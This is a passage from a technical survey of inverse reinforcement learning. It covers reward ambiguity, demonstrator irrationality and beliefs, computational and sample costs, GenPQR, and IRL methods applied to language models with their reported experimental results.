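The method replaces a model of how people err with a numerical limit, which can also be wrong. In the example with 10% of presses on b, a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.1 would allow C to be better than B by at most 0.5, which would exclude the true reward. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

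Two results concern how close the set of rewards comes to the set that an optimal demonstrator would not have ruled out. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to behave almost optimally. The second doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but for every badly wrong reward there must be a demonstrator whose limit rules it out.

The second condition is more demanding than having every skill represented. Suppose a route has two junctions, each correct turn is worth 1, and each of two drivers gets only one junction right, a different one for each. Both drivers lose 1, so both limits are 1. Now consider a reward that gives 1 for the wrong turn at the first junction and 0.5 for either turn at the second. Under this reward, one driver loses 1 and the other loses nothing. Both losses are within the limits, so the reward stays in the set even though it favours the wrong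 turn at the first junction.

In the main experiment, the demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and the optimal route required using the right portals. In the first case, demonstrator k knew k portals, so later demonstrators were better. In the second, each knew only one portal. The table shows how much return the optimal policy loses under the learned reward, so zero is best.

| Demonstrators | Later ones better: limits | Later ones better: maximum entropy | One portal each: limits | One portal each: maximum entropy |
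|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy learned almost nothing from adding demonstrators who each knew one portal. Nineteen of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal, and the method treats what most of them did as evidence of what is rewarding. The same error occurs on a smaller scale when a demonstrator presses the wrong button. The comparison is less informative about maximum-entropy methods that model each demonstrator's knowledge, because the baseline pooled all the data and gave every demonstrator the same temperature.

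Kim and colleagues obtained a similar result when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Five demonstrators could each use only one of five calculation tools correctly. The learned score was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average when the demonstrators' limits were declared, but only 32% of the time with maximum entropy, below the 50% that constant scores would have achieved.

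Constant rewards always satisfy the constraints, so the method still needs a rule for choosing a reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse, such as a random policy or, for the language model, the model before fine-tuning. This resembles Ng and Russell's margin but compares whole policies instead of single actions.

### Can a learner infer the irrationality too?

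Another approach is to infer both the reward and how the demonstrator errs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot separate the two by observing behaviour, even if we prefer simple explanations. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. If there are no restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy. The table gives four explanations of a demonstrator who always presses c, and what each predicts if a and c swap destinations.

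| Reward | Planner | Predicted press after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 for A, B, C | Maximises return | a |
| 0, −1, −2 for A, B, C | Minimises return | a |
| 1 for pressing c, otherwise 0 | Maximises the next reward only | c |
| 0 everywhere | Presses c whatever the reward | c |

Watching the demonstrator after the swap can rule out either the first two or the last two. But no observation can distinguish the first two from each other, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment. An assistant that acted on the second would seek out the state the demonstrator likes least.

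Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Running any explanation outputs the policy, and a short addition to its program can turn that policy into either of the last two explanations in the table. These degenerate explanations are therefore never much more complex than the simplest one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few extra symbols, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

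They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, for example that an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that differ between cultures and even within one person. They offer this part as a conjecture.

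The argument has limits, several of which Armstrong and Mindermann discuss. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest. They assume that a reasonable language can express the additions briefly. The argument also shows only that degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as the best one. If a chess program really does maximise its chance of winning, the true explanation may be the simplest, and a slight preference for simplicity might then favour it, though not reliably over the version with both signs reversed.

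In practice, a learner doesn't have to rely on simplicity alone. People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They propose building a minimal set of these into the learner. The three families of methods already make strong assumptions of this kind by fixing the planner in advance. A learner could instead start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to the data. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

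### Beliefs as well as preferences

A demonstrator can also plan perfectly but be wrong about the environment. Suppose a new user of the machine, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, believes that b leads to C and c leads to B, when the reverse is true. If soft-optimal, this user presses b 51% of the time and c 31%. A learner that assumes the user knows the dynamics infers rewards of 0, 2 and 1. From the presses alone, the learner cannot distinguish a mistaken user who prefers C from a well-informed one who prefers B. It could do so if the user chose directly between being in B and being in C.

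*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes the demonstrator's beliefs in its definition of the problem for both economics and machine learning. People maximise their expected reward given what they believe about the effects of their actions, so an observer needs those beliefs to infer their preferences. A learner can infer the beliefs along with the reward. According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and others did this in 2018 by learning the demonstrator's internal model of the dynamics, which made the inferred reward more accurate.

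Beliefs are hard to infer even when the goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that maximises an outcome the observer can measure. They assume the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its current environment. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the result also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

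Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit everything the observer has seen. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system could have either model, so the observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

Behaviour does narrow the possibilities. In this example, the system can't believe that treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by more than 40 percentage points, or better by more than 80. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when such limits rule out a decision. They are more likely to rule one out if the new situation was common during training, but only 40% of the original patients had the blood pressure that the second drug produces.

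## Computation, data and use at scale

Inverse reinforcement learning methods differ in what knowledge of the environment they require and how they use computing time. Linear-programming methods solve one large linear program, maximum-entropy methods plan again after every change to the reward, and adversarial methods use trial runs instead of planning.

### The size of a linear program

Ng and Russell's linear program requires the dynamics and the demonstrator's action in every state. Written out in full for m states and k actions, it has 3m variables, which are each state's reward, its smallest gap tₛ and a limit on the absolute value of its reward. Optimality and the definition of tₛ each require m(k − 1) inequalities, the absolute values require 2m and the bound R_max requires m, for a total of m(2k + 1). This is m more than in Zhu and colleagues' version.

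| Problem | States | Actions | Variables | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state machine | 3 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 16 × 16 grid | 256 | 5 | 768 | 2,816 |
| 100 × 100 grid | 10,000 | 5 | 30,000 | 110,000 |

The number of inequalities is manageable even for the largest grid, but storing their coefficients can take a lot of memory. The matrix (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ can have very few zeros, because a state may eventually lead to most of the others. With four alternative actions, the matrices for the largest grid could contain 400 million numbers, or about 3.2 gigabytes. Junca and Leiva's form instead keeps the state values V as unknowns. This adds 10,000 variables, but each constraint involves only the few squares the agent can reach in one step.

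### The cost of one maximum-entropy gradient

A maximum-entropy learner computes each gradient by running a backward pass to find the policy and a forward pass to count visits. If each action has b possible next states, one sweep through the environment takes about mkb operations. With N sweeps in each direction, a gradient takes about 2mkbN operations, plus a smaller number to add up the features.

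Each sweep of the backward pass multiplies the remaining error by the discount factor γ, so a higher γ requires more sweeps. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 10 sweeps when γ is 0.5 and 688 when it is 0.99. On the 100 × 100 grid with five possible next states per action and γ = 0.99, computing one gradient takes about 340 million operations.

The learner must repeat this after every change in the weights because the gradient compares the observed visits with those expected under the current weights. Raising the reward of one state also raises the value of every state that leads to it, so the policy can change almost everywhere. Starting from the previous values saves some sweeps if the weights change only slightly.

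The taxi study required more computation because every trip had its own destination and needed its own backward pass. The road network had 900,000 transitions, and the training set had roughly 1,850 trips. If each pass took 300 sweeps, one exact gradient would need about a trillion operations. This helps explain why Ziebart and colleagues considered only a limited class of paths during training.

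Random outcomes can make the search for the weights harder too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the feature-matching objective, V(s₀) − w·μ̂, stays convex when outcomes are random, but that maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions is generally a non-convex problem. On a recorded trajectory, the two objectives differ by terms of the form V(s') − E[V(s')], which measure how much better each outcome was than expected. The soft value V is convex in the weights, so subtracting its average can create several local optima. In a deterministic environment these terms are zero, so the two objectives agree. With random outcomes, it is unclear whether any algorithm can maximise the likelihood efficiently.

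### Why adversarial training is unstable

An adversarial learner needs trial runs in every round. It also trains its policy on a reward that changes whenever the classifier does, and its classifier on negative examples that change whenever the policy does. On the three-state machine, the press rates overshot and then settled, but the policy and classifier were both trained to completion in every round. Neural networks that take only a few training steps per round may not settle.

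Progress is also hard to measure in adversarial learning. A rising return, which in ordinary reinforcement learning means that the policy is improving, may only mean that the classifier has become worse at distinguishing the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's.

The classifier can also overfit. When states are continuous, a new trajectory almost never passes through exactly the same states as a recorded one. A flexible classifier can therefore memorise 25 demonstrations and separate them from new trajectories, even if the policy is identical to the demonstrator's. The classifier's output D should then be ½ everywhere, but it is close to 1 on the recordings and close to 0 elsewhere. The policy gets a reward for staying near the recorded states, whether or not the demonstrator cared about them.

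Users can limit overfitting with a smaller classifier, fewer classifier updates or a penalty on abrupt changes in its output, but each needs tuning. Other implementation choices matter as much. In Zhang and colleagues' transfer experiments, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to learn the reward largely determined whether the reward was useful.

### How much data the guarantees require

When the dynamics are unknown, a linear program has to use estimates of them. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) work out how many observed transitions are enough in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the learner knows the demonstrator's hard-optimal policy in every state.

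Write F for any row of (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹. A reward makes the demonstrator optimal if F·R ≥ 0 for every state and every alternative action. If every suitable nonzero reward makes some F·R exactly zero, then a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can make it negative, and no finite number of samples removes this risk. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 keeps every F·R at or above a positive number β. They then solve

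minimise Σₛ |R(s)| subject to F·R ≥ 1 for every state and every other action

This is a type of support vector machine, a standard method for separating points with a flat boundary. It excludes the zero reward without a penalty weight λ. On the machine, its solution is (0, 0, 1), and β is 1.

The value of β determines how accurate the dynamics have to be. Suppose every entry of the estimated vectors is within ε of the truth. The solution's absolute rewards then sum to at most 1/(β − ε), so under the true dynamics each F·R is at least 1 − ε/(β − ε). This is zero or more as long as ε is at most β/2. Komanduru and Honorio convert this condition into a number of samples:

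N ≥ ( 64 / (pβ²) ) × [ ( (m − 1)γ + 1 ) / (1 − γ)² ]² × log(4mk/δ)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and every state must be reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least p. They summarise the bound as growing with m² log(mk). But p cannot exceed 1/m, so the bound grows at least as fast as m³ log(mk). The discount factor γ can matter even more, because the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 16 when γ is 0.5 and 100 million when γ is 0.99.

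The formula requires about 81,000 samples for the three-state machine with randomly pressed buttons and δ = 0.05. Someone who knew the machine was deterministic could learn its dynamics from nine presses, one for each button in each state.

In simulations with five and seven states and a discount factor of 0.1, the demonstrator's policy was optimal under the learned reward in almost every trial once the sample was about as large as the theory suggested. Ng and Russell's linear program did much worse with the same estimated dynamics, probably because its constraints allow exact ties, which small errors can turn into violations. The theory guarantees only that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the learned reward, so that reward can still be any member of the feasible set.

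In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study how to estimate the whole set of feasible rewards without collecting more data. The available data are recordings of a hard-optimal demonstrator and of a second policy, which must have some chance of taking the demonstrator's actions in every state the demonstrator visits. A reward is feasible if the demonstrator's policy earns the highest return from the usual starting states, so behaviour in states the demonstrator never reaches doesn't matter.

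If nobody in the recordings took an action, the learner can't know where it leads. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets of rewards. The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal wherever the untried actions lead, and the outer set contains those that do so for at least one possible destination.

Suppose nobody pressed button a on the machine. The true reward, (0, 1, 2), belongs to the inner set because no destination is better than C. A second reward adds a bonus of 0.8 for pressing a in state A. Pressing a once there and c afterwards returns 0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 2 for always pressing c, so the demonstrator is still optimal. But if a led to C, pressing it would return 2.8, so the second reward belongs only to the outer set.

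The algorithm estimates the dynamics by counting transitions, and a separate procedure checks whether a candidate reward belongs to either set. For recordings of H steps with m states and k actions, the check takes time proportional to Hm²k, or about a million operations for 20 steps, 100 states and 5 actions.

The number of demonstrations required does not depend on the desired accuracy, because a deterministic demonstrator reveals its action in a state the first time it goes there. If its rarest state appears in 1% of demonstrations, about 300 demonstrations will include it with 95% confidence. The number of other recordings required grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the sets, and in the worst case with H⁴. A second algorithm needs more data but also guarantees, with high probability, that the true feasible set contains the estimated inner set and lies within the outer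 one.

Soft-optimal demonstrators allow stronger statistical results. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the learner knows the dynamics, that episodes have a fixed length, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features. They also assume that every change in the weights affects behaviour, which rules out the usual ambiguity. Under these assumptions, the part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's and the learned policy's trajectories that comes from limited data shrinks as 1/n with n recordings, once n is large enough. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, so reducing the bound tenfold took a hundred times as much data instead of ten times.

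If dynamics are deterministic and the features can represent the true reward, the expected divergence is about d/(2n) for large n. With R(A) fixed at 0, the machine has two unknown weights (d = 2), so 1,000 recordings (n = 1,000) leave a divergence of about 0.001. The squared error in the weights also shrinks as 1/n if each direction counts according to how strongly it affects behaviour, so a weight that hardly affects behaviour can still be far from its true value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under these conditions, no method can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

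Behavioural cloning reaches the same rate if the policy itself has a simple form with d features. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, IRL is preferable when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to describe directly. None of these three sets of results covers a neural-network reward trained against a classifier.

### Replacing the inner loop with classification and regression

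*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes GenPQR, a method for avoiding repeated planning. It needs only recorded transitions from a soft-optimal demonstrator. The reward is log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')], where π is the demonstrator's policy and V is some value function, so once the learner has estimated π, it only has to estimate V.

The data cannot determine V, so the user has to supply a normalisation, which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

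Σₐ μ(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s)

The user chooses both the weights μ, which must sum to one, and the averages g. Putting all the weight on one action gives the econometricians' rule of fixing that action's reward. The method then has five steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, u(s, a).
2. Set Q(s, a) to zero for every state and action.
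3. For every recorded transition from s to s', calculate the target u(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a' | s') Q(s', a').
4. Fit a new Q to these targets by ordinary regression, and return to step 3 until Q settles.
5. Calculate the reward R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a' | s) Q(s, a') + g(s).

The regressions estimate W(s), the value of following μ when the reward is u − g. Substituting the settled Q into step 5 gives R(s, a) = u(s, a) + γE[W(s')] − W(s), which is the formula above with V = −W. Averaging step 5 with the weights μ gives g(s), as the normalisation requires. The learner never searches for an optimal policy because μ is fixed from the start and is the only policy it has to evaluate.

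Suppose the user knows that the machine's three buttons have an average reward of 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C. The logarithms of the demonstrator's press rates are −1.68, −1.18 and −0.68. The table shows the rewards inferred for pressing a, b and c if the learner stops after one or two regressions.

| Regressions | Rewards in A | Rewards in B | Rewards in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |
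| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

After one regression, the learner still infers that the demonstrator likes button c. The second regression accounts for where the buttons lead and recovers the rewards exactly.

Two rounds are enough only because the machine is so simple. In general, each round multiplies the error from stopping early by the discount factor γ, so a γ of 0.99 may require hundreds of rounds. Each round can consist of a few training steps on the same neural network, which limits the computation needed.

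The method has difficulty with demonstrators who rarely make mistakes, because it uses the logarithms of very small probabilities. Estimating a press rate as 0.0005 instead of 0.00005 is a tiny error in the probability but changes its logarithm by 2.3.

In simulations with continuous states and deterministic transitions, the paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that relies on one action with a known reward. Both methods used the same AIRL policy estimate. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward, averaged over 100 runs.

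| Recorded trajectories | Share of steps with the known action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR was largest when the known action was rare in the data, because GenPQR learns from transitions with every action. It also took about 30% less time. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

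A second data set can supply the normalisation. For example, a hospital might have one set of records with treatments but no outcomes and another with outcomes but no treatments. If doctors followed the same policy in both, the average outcome in each state gives g, with the doctors' policy as μ. In one such simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories of outcomes reduced GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21. The true reward satisfied the normalisation in these tests, so they don't show how much error a wrong normalisation would cause.

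### Language models: known dynamics, but too many states

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In IRL terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The dynamics are therefore known and deterministic, so the problems that random outcomes cause for maximum-entropy and adversarial methods don't arise. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token continuations of a prompt, so no algorithm can visit every state.

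Restricting the reward to states doesn't resolve the ambiguity here either. Each state includes the token the model has just added, so a state-only reward can still favour or penalise any choice of token. The environment also isn't decomposable, because two texts can follow the same text in one step only if they are identical except for their last token.

### Supervised fine-tuning as soft IRL

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict each next token of example answers. Researchers usually regard this as plain imitation. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that it is also a special case of IQ-Learn, an IRL method from 2021 that trains one function Q and derives both the policy and the reward from it. With no discounting and no penalty on rewards, IQ-Learn maximises the following quantity, averaged over the demonstrations:

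Σₜ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The term in brackets is the reward implied by Q, so the expression is the demonstrator's return minus the best soft return, as in maximum causal entropy. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) in each term gives

Σₜ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) ] + Σₜ [ V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀)

The value is zero once the text has ended, so the second sum reduces to V(s₀) and cancels the last term. This leaves Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the log probability of the demonstration, which is the objective that supervised fine-tuning maximises.

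The equivalence is correct, but it adds no information about the demonstrator's preferences. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that fitting any class of policies by maximum likelihood is equivalent to soft IRL with the logarithms of those policies as rewards. Unrestricted AIRL learns these same rewards, so further training on them with an entropy bonus would only reproduce the fine-tuned model.

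Li and colleagues also argue that near the optimum the reward is at least as stable as the policy. Their proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, which the equivalence excludes. Under that penalty, the optimal reward is also whichever one minimises the penalty, whatever the demonstrator did, much like the flat reward that GAIL reaches. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust the reward recovered from fine-tuning.

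To improve on the fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues reward each token with its log probability under that model minus its log probability under the same model halfway through fine-tuning. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. They subtract the second term because a log probability is never positive, so training on the first term alone favours short answers. Five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total log probability of −3.5, while ten have −6.9.

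They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a public data set, and then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, GPT-4o compared each model's answers from before and after this further training. The table shows how often it chose the later answers, where 50% means no difference.

| Model | Reward for each token | Same reward, paid only at the end | Without the halfway model |
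|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

Two other methods that learn only from demonstrations, SPIN and GSIL, scored between 51.4% and 57.1%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the new reward raised the fine-tuned models' scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

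Training on log probabilities alone made all four models worse on these prompts (last column), which supports the argument that they are not a useful reward by themselves. The improvement depends on the comparison with the halfway model, and the equivalence with IRL doesn't provide that comparison. Li and colleagues tested the reward by training policies on it, but they used each reward to train only the model it came from. The only evidence that the reward identifies good and bad steps is one illustrative arithmetic problem, in which a wrong number received a low reward.

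### Adversarial rewards for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces R-AIRL, which trains a classifier to score the tokens in a model's written reasoning. R-AIRL labels the model's reasoning as good if its final answer matches the expert's and as bad if it doesn't, because a classifier trained to separate the expert's text from the model's would mostly learn to recognise the expert's style. The bad examples also include expert solutions with inserted errors. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL, but R-AIRL's classifier doesn't include the policy's probabilities.

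This is a weaker test of IRL than one would expect from the name, because when the expert's answer is correct, labelling the model's answer by whether it agrees with the expert's is almost the same as marking it right or wrong. The baseline, supervised fine-tuning, learns only from the expert's solutions and gets no feedback on the model's own attempts.

The experiments used three models and three data sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic with human-written solutions), MMLU-Pro (questions from many scientific fields) and MedReason (clinical questions). The classifier was trained on only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. The table shows the percentage of unseen questions that each model answered correctly on its first attempt.

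| Data set and model | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
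| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

Scoring only the last token beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. The gains on GSM8K were about 14 to 16 points. The other four gains were between 0.4 and 1.7 points and may be due to chance, since the published error margins were around 2 points on each score.

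The last column shows how unstable adversarial training still is. With a reward for every token, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 38.4% of the arithmetic questions correctly, far below the fine-tuned model. The researchers attribute such failures to classification errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. They also found that the learned reward could keep rising while the share of correct answers did not, especially when the classifier scored more tokens. The classifier's accuracy is also an unreliable measure of progress, because it approaches 50% both when the policy has become good and when the classifier has become bad. To make training more stable, the researchers trained the classifier for 250 steps before updating the policy.

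The reward can also be used to select answers without further training. Using it to pick one of 16 solutions written by the model gave higher accuracy than a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the Qwen2.5-7B model that had scored 38.4%, but that model still scored well below ordinary fine-tuning. More convincingly, using rewards learned with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to select answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved accuracy in all 18 combinations of training and test data, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

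A third test compared the reward with known labels. The researchers changed one number or operator in a correct arithmetic solution and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. With the classifiers trained on every token, the largest drop fell within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. Natural mistakes may be harder to find, since the classifiers had seen deliberately inserted errors during training.

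R-AIRL's reward did well at selecting answers and locating errors. It also trained policies, but those policies learned alongside the reward. The main experiments did not train a new policy on the finished reward. Guided cost learning did much worse at pouring almonds when tested that way.
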